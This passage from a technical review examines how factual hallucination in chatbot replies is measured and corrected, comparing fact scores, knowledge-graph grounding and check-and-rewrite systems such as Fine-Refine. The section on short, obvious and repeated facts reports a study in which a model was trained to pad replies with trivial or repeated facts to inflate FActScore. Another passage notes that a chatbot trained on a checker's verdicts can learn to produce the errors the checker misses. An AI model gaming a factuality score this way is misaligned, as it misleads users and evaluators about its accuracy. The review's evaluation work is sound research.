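| Five uncheckable inventions added to the original | 4 | 1 | 10 | 27% | 80% | 67% |

Deleting the refuted fact raises the dialogue fact score to 100%. It also raises the unverifiable share, because the same five unverifiable facts are now out of nine rather than ten. A small rise in the unverifiable share after correction therefore does not by itself mean the correction made the reply worse.

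The other two changes make the reply no better or clearly worse, but the dialogue fact score doesn't fall in either case. Replacing a wrong date with a vague claim that nobody can check gives a perfect score. Adding five invented facts leaves the score at 80%, because its numerator and denominator both exclude unverifiable facts. The share of unverifiable facts rises in both cases, so readers need to see it alongside the dialogue fact score.

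Together, the two numbers also give the share of all facts that are supported:

S / (S + R + N) = dialogue fact score × (1 − unverifiable share)

This calculation can show that the share of supported facts fell even though the dialogue fact score rose. *Fine-Refine* (Chen, Gan and Purver, 2026) tested Self-Refine, in which a model criticises its own reply and rewrites it. On HybriDialogue, Self-Refine raised the dialogue fact score of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.7% to 81.7%, but the share of unverifiable facts rose from 50.6% to 61.2%. Supported facts therefore fell from about 39% of all facts to about 32%, while refuted facts fell from about 10% to 7%.

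The same trade-off can affect the choice between two systems. In the 2025 tests on OpenDialKG, G-Retriever, which looks up facts in a knowledge graph, had a dialogue fact score of 84.8%, compared with 69.3% for the plain language model Flan-T5-XXL. But 62.7% of G-Retriever's facts were unverifiable, compared with 36.6% of Flan-T5-XXL's. Roughly 32% of all G-Retriever's facts were supported and 6% were refuted, compared with 44% and 19% for Flan-T5-XXL. G-Retriever is the better choice if false statements do the most damage, but Wikipedia could confirm a smaller share of its facts.

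A high unverifiable share is hard to interpret because it can come from opinions, questions or invented facts. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed to remove the harmless part by extracting only verifiable claims, leaving out advice, opinions and fiction. Even so, when people compared 320 extracted claims with Google search results, they found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted and about 42% inconclusive. The dialogue fact score for those labels would be 95%.

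Song and colleagues count inconclusive claims as unsupported, which gives 55%. This way, a chatbot's inventions still count as unsupported when nobody has written about the subject. But true claims also count as unsupported when the search misses the right page or the claim is too vague to look up. One inconclusive claim was that an unidentified systematic review on sex differences in the effects of nicotine appeared in a certain journal in 2019.

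### Why not compare a reply with a good answer?

Before fact-level scores, researchers often compared a chatbot's reply with a reference reply, usually written by a person. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appears in both in the same order. Both came from tasks such as translation and summarisation, where good outputs resemble each other, but many different replies can be good in conversation.

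One of the 2025 test conversations turns to the actress Hayden Panettiere, who voiced a character in the film *A Bug's Life*. The human reply expresses surprise that Kevin Spacey "also voiced a character in that movie". Flan-T5-XXL only repeated that she voiced a character in the cartoon, and scored 13.0 on BLEU and 30.8 on ROUGE-L. With facts from a knowledge graph, the same model named the character, Dot, but scored 0 on BLEU and 23.1 on ROUGE-L. The more informative reply scored lower because it lacked the phrase "voiced a character in", which the vague reply happened to share with the human reply.

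Entity F1 compares only the names in the chatbot's reply and the reference reply, so it ignores differences in wording but also what the reply says about those names. In an earlier study, a chatbot wrote that French cuisine had influenced Italian cuisine when, according to its source, Italian cuisine had influenced French cuisine. The claim is false even though all the names match. Entity F1 also gives a correct answer no credit for the names it adds if the reference reply doesn't answer the user's question.

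The two kinds of score can therefore move in opposite directions. When Flan-T5-Large, a smaller version of Flan-T5-XXL, was given knowledge-graph facts and clearer references, its dialogue fact score on OpenDialKG rose from 67.8% to 74.3%, while its entity F1 fell from 16.4 to 15.0. For Flan-T5-XXL, one of the four additions that Chen and colleagues tried raised both scores, so their description of the trends as "almost opposite" is a little strong.

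Two projects from 2021 already compared dialogue replies with a source instead of a reference. One of them, *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021), picks out a name or phrase in the reply, generates a question that the phrase answers, and looks for the answer in the source. It then compares the two answers and averages the results over all the questions. For example, when a chatbot said that coffee is very acidic, the method generated the question "What is very acidic?" The source described coffee as slightly acidic, so the question had no answer there and the score was 0.

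Honovich and colleagues mixed good and bad replies to simulate systems with between 5% and 25% inconsistent replies. Q²'s ranking of these systems had an average correlation of 0.98 with the true order, compared with 0.31 for BLEU. On single replies it was right only 77.3% of the time, so here too the method made many individual mistakes despite good averages. Small talk caused some of them. When a chatbot said that purple was its favourite colour and lies between red and blue, the method generated the question "What is purple?" and compared the reply's answer, "my favorite color", with the encyclopaedia's.

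BEGIN, a benchmark from the same year, had people label whole replies. Honovich and colleagues describe its first version as having separate labels for replies that were supported by the source, contradicted by it, hallucinated, off-topic or generic. The current label "not enough information" combines the last three, which makes the unverifiable share much harder to interpret. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), the paper on BEGIN, also suggests that chatbots of that period produced so much unsupported content because they learned from human conversations, in which people often say things that no source contains.

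### Short, obvious and repeated facts

FActScore and the dialogue fact score both measure precision, the share of a reply's statements that are correct, and ignore what the reply leaves out. A chatbot can therefore score well by making a single safe statement. Min and colleagues cite a short biography of Mary I of England that scores well but never mentions how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. They recommend also reporting how often a model declines to answer and how many facts it gives. In their automatic tests, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4 gave 61 facts per biography and ChatGPT gave 37.

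SAFE, a 2024 method that checks facts with Google Search, builds length into the score. It sets a number of facts, K, that a complete reply should contain. VeriScore uses the same formula. If a reply has S supported claims out of C extracted ones, then

P = S / C

R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

Suppose K is 20. A reply with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.25, so its score is 0.40. A reply with 25 claims, 20 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1, so its score is 0.89. FActScore would rank the first reply higher.

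The methods differ in what they extract before applying the formula. SAFE turned one sentence about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that it is a place. Human raters preferred VeriScore's extracted claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

K is hard to set for conversation. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims in the compared models' replies within a domain, so adding wordier models to the comparison can lower a model's score. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which applies VeriScore with GPT-5 as the checker, uses the median number of supported claims instead, so its recall figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Neither choice suits a question whose ideal answer is one fact, such as how old George Harrison was when an album came out. With a K of 5, that answer would score 0.33.

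Counting facts also does nothing about quality. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, to write two kinds of useless biography. One kind stated things that are true of almost anyone, and the other repeated easy facts in different words. Both scored far higher than the model's normal biographies:

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE | SAFE | SAFE with CORE |
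|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |

Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies, made about half of their supported facts false, and added empty or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the FActScore of the damaged biographies rose above that of the originals.

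CORE filters the facts before the checker sees them. It starts from statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes", and estimates how likely each fact is given one of those statements. The weight of a fact c is

w(c) = the smallest value of −log p(c | h) over all such statements h

A fact that is 99% likely gets a weight of about 0.01, and one that is 5% likely gets about 3. CORE then keeps the set of facts with the greatest total weight in which no fact follows from another. For example, CORE drops "Michael Collins was a pilot" if the set contains the fact that he was the command module pilot of Apollo 11. It also requires most of the chosen facts to follow from the original text, in case the splitting model has made something up.

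The table shows that this works against the two tricks the researchers tried, but they warn that other tricks may still work. The filter can also lower the scores of ordinary text. On normal medical answers, SAFE's score fell from 83.4% to 71.3% when they added CORE. The researchers judged the filter by whether bad text stopped scoring well, so they had no human ratings to show which score was more accurate.

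### True facts in a misleading order

A reply can mislead even when every fact in it is true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of Amy, who left Mike after he was violent and later went out with John. If a text mentions the outing first, Mike's violence looks like a reaction to it, and some of the blame shifts to Amy.

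MontageLie is a test built from 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, and a program shuffled their order. The model then wrote a new text in which the events happened in the shuffled order. It wrote four versions for each summary, with the order ranging from heavily shuffled to nearly correct. People checked a sample of 200 of these texts and found that at least 98% kept the original events and at least 96% changed the meaning.

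The results use AUC, the chance that a method scores a correct summary higher than a misleading one. Guessing gives 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, about the same as guessing, and ROUGE, which compares words, reached about 54%. The best existing method, showing GPT-4o-mini the whole text and asking for a rating, reached 64.2%. FActScore used the same model as its checker, so the 14-point difference comes from the method. A stronger checker would not fix this, because it would still check the facts one at a time, without the order that makes them misleading.

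Zheng and colleagues' solution, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions. It checks each fact as usual, then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source, and lowers the score for events that are out of place. It reached 65.3%, far better than FActScore but only about one point better than judging the text as a whole. Whole-text judgement improved with model size in the Qwen3 family, from 50.9% for the smallest to 63.5% for the largest, so newer models may well do better than any of these.

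The test is more relevant to long narratives than to ordinary chat, where a two-sentence reply leaves little to rearrange. Rearrangement matters more when a chatbot explains how a dispute began or the order in which a patient's symptoms appeared. A developer can cover such cases by checking the whole reply once after checking each fact separately.

### Can a checker grade its own corrections?

Many systems use the same checker to decide what to correct and to measure the improvement. Suppose a set of replies contains 100 facts, of which 20 are false, and the checker catches 12 and raises no false alarms. After the system deletes those 12, eight of the remaining 88 facts are still false, an error rate of 9%. If the same checker then scores the result with the same evidence, it finds no errors. Training a chatbot on a checker's verdicts carries a similar risk, because the chatbot can learn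 to produce the kinds of errors the checker misses.

A different checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two models from the same family may have learned from similar data and so overlook the same errors. Even two unrelated models will both fail if they search the same incomplete source. The dialogue fact score relies on a Llama model, so gains by a system that corrects itself with a smaller Llama model need other evidence.

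Studies of models as judges give some idea of how large the bias can be, although most of them examine whole replies and the simpler problem of a model preferring its own writing. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average than those of other models. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges favoured models from their own family more than human labellers or six unrelated judges did. Not every judge shows this preference. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash counted 31 hallucinated replies of its own and 29 from a competitor, o3-mini-high, although two other judges found that Gemini had the fewest.

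An average bias of about three points could create or erase many of the gains reported in papers on hallucination. The FACTS benchmark therefore combines three judge models from different developers, but this costs more, and a panel isn't always more accurate than its best member. In the Gemini comparison, o3-mini-high alone did better than the majority vote on one set of questions. Changing the judges also makes new results hard to compare with older ones. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the earlier benchmark's prompts but updated the judge models, so a difference between a model's old and new scores may come from the judges. For a system that corrects its own replies, the most convincing test is to have people label a sample of facts from before and after correction, without telling them which is which.

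## What did grounding in knowledge graphs achieve?

A knowledge graph stores its contents as single facts, so a program can check a reply against them without first splitting up the source text. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (The BFG, written by, Roald Dahl), and contains no pronouns. If a chatbot credits Dahl with *The Time Machine*, the program can list the books linked to him and find that this one is missing. However, graphs are incomplete, so a missing triple doesn't prove that a statement is false.

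Most dialogue systems built on this idea use *OpenDialKG* (2019), a collection of roughly 15,000 conversations between pairs of people who could draw on a graph of more than a million facts. But Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) found in *Neural Path Hunter* that 54.8% of the human replies mentioned names that neither the conversation nor nearby facts in the graph supported.

### Replacing wrong names in a finished reply

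Neural Path Hunter was an early check-and-rewrite system. To find out what the system needed to correct, the researchers trained GPT-2 on OpenDialKG, gave it the relevant triples, and had people judge 1,500 of its replies. The share containing hallucinations ranged from 21%, when the model always used the most likely next word, to 40%, when it sampled from the 20 most likely. With every decoding method, most of the hallucinated replies added something that was not in the nearby triples, and far fewer misused names that were.

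The main problem was wrong names, so the system replaces names and leaves the rest of the sentence alone:

1. A critic, which is a small language model, reads the conversation, the triples and the reply, and marks suspect names.
2. The system blanks out those names, and a second model uses the surrounding words to represent what belongs in each gap.
3. A third model turns each gap into a query, taking into account any name it has already filled in.
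4. The system scores the names in nearby triples against the query and inserts the best match.

The score multiplies three lists of numbers position by position and adds up the results:

s(c, q, o) = Σ cᵢqᵢoᵢ

In one conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2's response wrongly listed *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man* among his other books, and the system replaced them with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

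For each of three chatbots, people then judged 200 replies that the critic had flagged. For the GPT-2 chatbot, the share with hallucinations fell from 97.5% to 56.5%, and the other two chatbots improved by similar amounts. Fluency fell by 3 to 5.5 percentage points. These figures exclude hallucinations the critic missed, and in a separate test on 500 replies, it detected only 61% of the hallucinated text. If it flagged a similar share of hallucinated replies, the system repaired only about a quarter of all hallucinated replies.

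The paper's main result is a 20.35% improvement in FeQA, an automatic measure that, like Q², compares answers from the reply with answers from the source. This matches the average relative gain for the three chatbots, whose scores rose from 26.5 to 29.0, from 23.1 to 27.2 and from 19.5 to 26.2. Human replies scored only 33.3, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad reply.

The critic was essential despite its mistakes. When the researchers skipped it and replaced every name in GPT-2's replies, the FeQA score fell from 26.5 for the uncorrected replies to 18.2, because replacing correct names did more harm than replacing wrong ones did good.

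Some repairs replaced one error with another. When asked for a book similar to *Thirteen Reasons Why*, the chatbot recommended *The Sea of Monsters* "by John Green". The critic correctly flagged Green as an error, but the nearby triples covered only *Thirteen Reasons Why*, so the system inserted that book's author, Jay Asher. In a conversation about the footballer Wayne Rooney, the highest-scoring triple gave his nationality, and the revised reply said he was "married to United Kingdom".

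### Plausible names are the hardest to catch

Because nobody had labelled enough real errors, Dziri and colleagues trained the critic on artificial ones. They made these by replacing names in human replies with others of the same type, or by swapping subject and object, as in "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". Das, Saha and Srihari (2023) argue in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems* that real errors are often subtler.

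They distinguish eight types of error. The first three involve names that don't appear in the nearby triples. If the right answer is the director Christopher Nolan, a chatbot might name another director (Steven Spielberg), a very different person (Joe Biden) or a related organisation (Warner Bros.). Three more types misuse names that do appear there, and the last two follow from a wrong name earlier in the conversation. In 800 replies from GPT-2, the most common error was a similar but unsupported name, like Spielberg for Nolan, which affected 9% to 16% of replies, depending on the method used to select words.

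The researchers then created artificial examples of all eight types of error, in a dataset called FADE, and trained detectors on them. The detectors did worst on the most common type, similar names, where the best one caught 68.8% of the affected replies, compared with 84% to 91% for the other types.

Training on FADE helped detectors catch errors of this kind. On 500 replies that people had checked, the best detector trained on FADE had an F1 score of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for one trained on Neural Path Hunter's artificial errors. But 300 of those replies came from FADE, which gave its detectors an advantage. On two other dialogue benchmarks, BEGIN and FaithDial, the FADE detectors did worse than models trained on a general dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

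### Using the graph while writing

A system can also use the triples to guide the reply as the model writes it. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *RHO (ρ)*, did this with BART, another small language model. RHO puts the triples into the prompt as text and also changes how the model represents names and relations from the conversation. A language model represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. For a word that belongs to a name or relation in the graph, RHO adds two more vectors:

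w_new = w + w_local + w_global

The local vector represents that one name or relation. The global vector combines all the triples supplied for the conversation and gives more weight to those most relevant to the word. If the user mentions *X-Men 2*, for example, the triple naming its director can influence how the model represents the title. RHO then drafts several replies, and a separate model picks the one from which it can best recover the supplied triples.

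The paper reports that RHO scored 17.54% higher on FeQA than GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter. That is a relative gain, from 40.83 to 47.99, or about seven points. Some of it may come from the change of language model, since RHO uses BART. RHO's gain over BART with Neural Path Hunter, which scored 42.41, was 5.6 points, or 13%. FeQA scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Ji and colleagues calculated the 40.83 for GPT-2 with Neural Path Hunter, but Dziri and colleagues had reported only 28.98 for the same combination.

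Human annotators also favoured RHO, rating 81.7% of its replies as faithful, compared with 75.0% for BART and 72.7% for GPT-2, both used with Neural Path Hunter. RHO still reached 80.7% without the step of choosing among drafts, so that step contributed little. Each figure comes from only 100 replies, so the one-point difference could easily be chance.

GPT-2 and BART are far weaker than the models in current chatbots, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest. The two projects did show that using a graph during or after writing could reduce hallucination, but many errors remained in both cases.

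### Finding the right triples first

By 2025, larger models could use triples written out in the prompt, which made choosing the right ones more important. Chen and colleagues, who also introduced the dialogue fact score, designed two systems that resolve references and select triples before writing a reply but don't check the reply afterwards.

In the Hayden Panettiere conversation from the previous section, the user says of *A Bug's Life*, "I didn't know she voiced a character in that". A Llama 3 model first replaces "she" with "Hayden Panettiere" and "that" with "A Bug's Life". A second Llama 3 model scores each triple for relevance to the conversation, and the highest-scoring ones include (Dot, voice actor, Hayden Panettiere). The system gives the selected triples and the conversation to Flan-T5-XXL, a language model from 2022, which generates the reply that Panettiere voiced Dot in *A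 Bug's Life*.

The new detail, Dot, comes from the triple, but the film's title comes from the conversation, so this triple would not have revealed a mistake if the other speaker had named the wrong film. Checking the full reply would require another triple linking Dot to the film.

Selecting triples by meaning also avoids useless ones. When a user asked for films starring Chiaki Kuriyama, a keyword search returned triples about her given name and birthplace. KAPING, an earlier method that compares vectors of the text and the triples, returned her occupations. The new method returned films she appears in, including *Kill Bill Volume 1*.

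TG-DRG, the system in the Panettiere example, gives the triples to a language model as text and doesn't require further training of that model. The other system, GA-DRG, uses a neural network to combine the selected triples into a single vector. It passes this vector and the conversation to Llama 2 7B, which the researchers trained further on the dialogue data.

They compared GA-DRG with G-Retriever, a system that He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, built for answering questions about graphs. G-Retriever finds the entries most similar to the question and gives each a "prize" for relevance. It then looks for the connected part of the graph with the highest value:

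value = total prizes − (cost per link × number of links)

G-Retriever selects relevant entries from a knowledge graph and can keep a less relevant one if it connects two relevant ones. Llama 2 7B then receives the selected entries both as text and as a vector. In a manual check of 100 replies about the contents of images, 77% of the entries that G-Retriever cited existed in the graph, compared with 31% for a model that received only a vector for the whole graph.

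### How large were the gains?

Chen and colleagues tested their systems on OpenDialKG and *HybriDialogue* (2022), which has more than 4,800 conversations that draw on tables and text. HybriDialogue came without triples, so they added them from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. All figures below are percentages.

| System | OpenDialKG: dialogue fact score | Unverifiable share | HybriDialogue: dialogue fact score | Unverifiable share |
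|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL alone | 69.29 | 36.62 | 53.06 | 50.62 |
| With KAPING | 73.00 | 32.07 | 63.84 | 48.94 |
| With TG-DRG, references unresolved | 76.20 | 31.42 | 66.62 | 46.49 |
| With TG-DRG, references resolved | 77.77 | 20.35 | 69.34 | 39.23 |
| G-Retriever | 84.79 | 62.65 | 70.29 | 55.77 |
| GA-DRG | 87.73 | 59.20 | 73.00 | 54.87 |

TG-DRG improved the dialogue fact score by 8.5 points on OpenDialKG and 16.3 points on HybriDialogue. KAPING, which chooses triples in a simpler way, improved it by 3.7 points on OpenDialKG and 10.8 points on HybriDialogue, most of TG-DRG's gain on the latter.

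The scores can be converted into shares of all facts, as in the previous section. On OpenDialKG, TG-DRG raised the supported share of Flan-T5-XXL's facts from about 44% to 62%, but lowered the refuted share only from about 19% to 18%. With the smaller Flan-T5-Large, the refuted share rose from about 15% to 18%, even though the dialogue fact score improved. The triples led the models to give much more checkable information, most of it correct, but did little to reduce the share of false statements.

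GA-DRG had the highest dialogue fact scores, beating G-Retriever by 2.9 points on OpenDialKG and 2.7 points on HybriDialogue. These are relative gains of 3.5% and 3.9%, although the paper's abstract gives 3.12% for HybriDialogue. On OpenDialKG, about 5% of GA-DRG's facts were refuted, but 59% were unverifiable, so its score of 87.73% covers less than half of its facts.

Human ratings also suggest that GA-DRG's replies often contained little information. Two annotators rated 50 replies per system for informativeness, from 0 to 2. On OpenDialKG, GA-DRG averaged 0.60, compared with 0.71 for G-Retriever and 1.65 for Flan-T5-XXL with TG-DRG. With so few replies, the gap between GA-DRG and G-Retriever could be chance, but the gap to TG-DRG is much larger. GA-DRG scored higher for coherence, with 2.00 compared with 1.47 for Flan-T5-XXL with TG-DRG. On HybriDialogue, GA-DRG averaged 1.82 for informativeness,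 about the same as G-Retriever's 1.84.

The lead over G-Retriever is also uncertain because Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once. When He and colleagues repeated their G-Retriever experiments four times, the score on one set of questions had a standard deviation of 1.2 points. HybriDialogue's test set has only 243 samples, so if each reply contained two verifiable facts, chance could move a score by about four points in either direction. Removing any one of GA-DRG's three main components lowered the dialogue fact score by 1.0 to 3.4 points, so the smallest of these effects may be due to chance.

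### What triples leave out

The triples can be out of date. OpenDialKG's original triples came from Freebase and were several years old, so Chen and colleagues replaced them with Wikidata triples. They still list changing facts as a limitation, since a triple about someone's job or spouse can become false if the graph isn't updated.

The triples themselves can also be wrong. RHO once replied that *The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt* "has genre Autobiography", which was faithful to the triple it received. Ji and colleagues criticised the reply for its mechanical wording, but it was also false, since the book is a biography by Edmund Morris.

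Ordinary triples cannot easily express many of the things people say in conversation. In one OpenDialKG exchange about the Minnesota Twins baseball team, a person replied that Todd Walker "drags the team down". The annotation for this opinion was (Todd Walker, Drafted, Minnesota Twins), so RHO replied that the Twins had drafted him. Ji and colleagues count this as a hallucination and say the relation should have been "Dragged". RHO's reply was true, since the Twins drafted Walker in 1994, but the triple was unrelated to the opinion.

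### Do newer models stick to the graph?

Newer models make much better use of triples without special training, but they still don't always follow them. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, gave models the exact triple that the human speaker had used in OpenDialKG. They then gave another model the triple without its object and had it look for the object in the reply. The score is the word overlap between the name it found and the correct one. Qwen-7B scored 85.2 without any training on the task, compared with 55.6 for DialogGSR, a small 2024 model built for graph-based dialogue.

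The researchers attribute many of the remaining failures to models using what they learned in training instead of the triple. To prevent this, they replaced names with labels such as "Person1" so that the model couldn't recognise whom the conversation was about. Scores rose by 0.3 to 5.0 points for all six models in the main test, but replies became slightly less natural for five of them.

This measures how closely a reply follows the triple, but a reply can be true and useful without mentioning the expected name. The measure is also imperfect. In tests where the text contained no valid answer, the model that looked for names still returned an answer 21% of the time.

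Two papers from 2026 describe the same problem in question answering with knowledge graphs. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) notes that models given a graph may still use their own knowledge or reason wrongly about the relations. *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that incorrect answers persist even when models receive relevant facts. Both papers present detectors that use the graph's structure to catch such errors after the model has answered.

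The evidence for dialogue systems still depends heavily on one dataset, OpenDialKG. Sheikhi and colleagues used only OpenDialKG because, they say, no more complex dataset for graph-based dialogue was available. Its graph and conversations were designed to go together, so these experiments don't show how well the methods would work when users ask a chatbot about things its graph doesn't cover.

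## Does correcting single facts beat correcting the whole reply?

Neural Path Hunter could replace only names, but a large language model can rewrite the whole reply, including its dates, numbers and relations. It still needs feedback on what to fix, either a verdict on each fact or a critique of the whole reply. Chen and colleagues used Fine-Refine, a 2026 system that checks and rewrites replies, to make the most direct comparison of these two kinds of feedback in dialogue.

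### How Fine-Refine works

The same language model writes the reply, splits it, checks it and rewrites it:

1. The model splits its reply into atomic facts, guided by two worked examples that resemble the reply.
2. For each fact, a search program uses the fact and the conversation to find four Wikipedia passages.
3. The model reads the fact, the conversation and the passages, reasons step by step, and gives one of the three usual verdicts.
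4. GPT-2 scores each fact for fluency.
5. The model receives a list of the facts with their verdicts and fluency scores, and rewrites the reply.
6. The system repeats these steps with the new reply and stops after three rewrites.

The average reply contained 8.22 atomic facts. One round therefore takes about ten calls to the model (one to split the reply, eight to check the facts and one to rewrite) and retrieves about 33 passages. Three rounds take about 30 calls, compared with one for an unchecked reply.

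The list in step 5 contains the verdicts but not the passages behind them. The rewriting model receives the verdict that a date is wrong but not the correct date, so it has to supply the date from its training, drop the claim or make it vaguer. Chen and colleagues also leave out the step-by-step reasoning, because it would make the list much longer and could add noise.

They included the fluency score to keep factual corrections from making the reply hard to read. It uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts the words of a text. If qᵢ is the perplexity of one fact, and q_min and q_max are the lowest and highest values in the reply, then

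fluency = 1 − (qᵢ − q_min) / (q_max − q_min + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In a reply with several facts, the most predictable one gets 1 and the least predictable one gets about 0, even if both read perfectly well. GPT-2 also scores the extracted facts and not the reply's own wording, so a low score may only mean that the splitting model phrased a fact awkwardly.

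### When a correction sounds worse

In one HybriDialogue conversation, the user learns that the decans are 36 groups of stars used in ancient Egyptian astronomy, and asks how many signs there are. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, replied that there are "36 signs in the decan, each representing a group of stars". Fine-Refine split the reply into two facts. It marked the first, that there are 36 signs in the decan, as false and the second, that each sign represents a group of stars, as true, which gave a dialogue fact score of 50%.

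The model then rewrote the reply as "There are 36 decans, each representing a group of stars", which raised the score to 100%. But another language model, Gemma3-27B, rated the new reply less natural (2.02, down from 2.56 on a scale from 1 to 3). Gemma3-27B's rating for how well the reply continued the conversation fell more, from 2.99 to 2.04.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower naturalness to the removal of the hallucinated part, and see a conflict between accuracy and dialogue quality, but that conflict may not be necessary here. The user asked about signs, and the corrected reply drops the word without explaining why. "They're called decans, and there are 36 of them" would have been both accurate and natural. The jump from 50% to 100% also exaggerates the benefit to the user, who got the right number both times.

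### How much did the scores improve?

The researchers tested Fine-Refine on 1,111 replies from HybriDialogue and 1,973 from OpenDialKG, using three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They compared it with Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which the model generates a critique of its whole reply. The table shows percentages after three rewrites.

| Model and method | HybriDialogue: dialogue fact score | Unverifiable share | OpenDialKG: dialogue fact score | Unverifiable share |
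|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, uncorrected | 77.41 | 50.28 | 86.79 | 49.60 |
| With Self-Refine | 79.65 | 63.10 | 77.12 | 59.20 |
| With Fine-Refine | 80.62 | 45.97 | 86.81 | 46.52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, uncorrected | 79.74 | 50.56 | 85.00 | 46.27 |
| With Self-Refine | 81.73 | 61.18 | 88.83 | 48.91 |
| With Fine-Refine | 85.89 | 41.62 | 88.84 | 36.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncorrected | 73.22 | 54.26 | 84.16 | 59.36 |
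| With Self-Refine | 75.66 | 61.99 | 85.14 | 60.65 |
| With Fine-Refine | 80.85 | 48.37 | 87.91 | 56.99 |

Fine-Refine's largest gain over no correction was 7.63 points, for Qwen3-8B on HybriDialogue. Mistral-7B's score on OpenDialKG rose only from 86.79 to 86.81. The share of unverifiable statements fell in all six cases, so the higher scores did not come from replacing false statements with vague ones.

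Naturalness also fell in all six cases, by 0.02 to 0.29 points. Chen and colleagues cite a 5.9% drop for Mistral-7B on HybriDialogue and call the trade-off acceptable because false statements can mislead users. But the largest drop, 9.8%, was for the same model on OpenDialKG, where the dialogue fact score hardly changed. The only factual benefit there was a three-point fall in the unverifiable share.

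These naturalness ratings are rough. On one collection of conversations, Gemma3-27B's ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with human ratings, while people's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with each other. On another collection, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.49. The drops in the ratings are small but all in the same direction, so they are unlikely to be only noise.

Most of the benefit can come from the first rewrite. For Qwen3-8B on HybriDialogue, the dialogue fact score rose from 73.22 to 79.39 after one rewrite, then to 80.74 after the second and 80.85 after the third, while naturalness fell slightly each time. Sawczyn and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used KG-Guard to correct answers drawn from knowledge graphs, and they suggest correcting only once to save computation. A single correction would suit the other two models in the Fine-Refine tests less well, because they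 made only about half of their HybriDialogue gains in the first rewrite.

### Did the gain come from working fact by fact?

Any check against Wikipedia might improve replies, so beating uncorrected replies doesn't show that single facts are the right unit to correct. Self-Refine offers the fairest comparison with fact-level correction. Its original feedback didn't explicitly cover factual accuracy, so Chen and colleagues added a factual judgement from the same checker, based on the same retrieved passages, and allowed the same number of rewrites.

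Fine-Refine's dialogue fact score was higher than Self-Refine's in all six comparisons, by 0.01 to 9.69 points. The largest lead was with Mistral-7B on OpenDialKG, where Self-Refine lowered the score by almost ten points and Fine-Refine left it unchanged. With Llama-3.1-8B on the same dataset, the two methods were nearly tied. The other four leads were between 1 and 5.2 points.

The leads of four and five points on HybriDialogue are probably real, but chance could explain the smaller leads. If the average of 8.22 facts applies to HybriDialogue, its test replies contain roughly 4,000 checkable facts. With that many facts, chance could shift the difference between two methods by about two points in either direction, or more if errors cluster in the same conversations.

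The two methods differed most in unverifiable facts, which the dialogue fact score leaves out. For Qwen3-8B on HybriDialogue, the scores convert into these estimated shares of all facts:

| Method | Supported | Refuted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 33% | 12% | 54% |
| Self-Refine | 29% | 9% | 62% |
| Fine-Refine | 42% | 10% | 48% |

These estimates assume that the published percentages were calculated from the facts in all replies combined. If they were instead calculated for each reply and then averaged, the true shares could be somewhat different.

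Fine-Refine and Self-Refine left about the same share of refuted facts, and by the same calculation Self-Refine's share was slightly lower in four of the six comparisons. Fine-Refine's advantage was that its rewritten replies contained many more statements supported by Wikipedia. For a user who mainly wants to avoid falsehoods, the two methods therefore differed less than their dialogue fact scores did.

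Self-Refine may also have had a technical problem. After its first rewrite, Qwen3-8B's HybriDialogue replies averaged 1.04 for naturalness, almost the lowest possible rating, and the dialogue fact score had dropped to 61.31. Scores this low suggest broken output, such as a critique in place of a reply, although the paper doesn't explain them. The second rewrite brought naturalness back to 2.87, so Self-Refine effectively had two working rewrites instead of three. The lost rewrite might explain part of Fine-Refine's lead, but not all of it, because Fine-Refine scored higher after one rewrite (79.39) than Self-Refine did after three (75.66).

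Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the feedback and measured the effect after one rewrite. For Qwen3-8B on HybriDialogue, feedback on the whole reply gave a dialogue fact score of 74.36, compared with 79.39 for the full method. This "Only Response" test compares whole-reply and fact-level feedback less cleanly than the Self-Refine test does. The researchers contrast it with versions that include factual verification, so it may have lacked any check against Wikipedia. If so, the five-point difference could come from the evidence rather than from splitting the reply into single facts.

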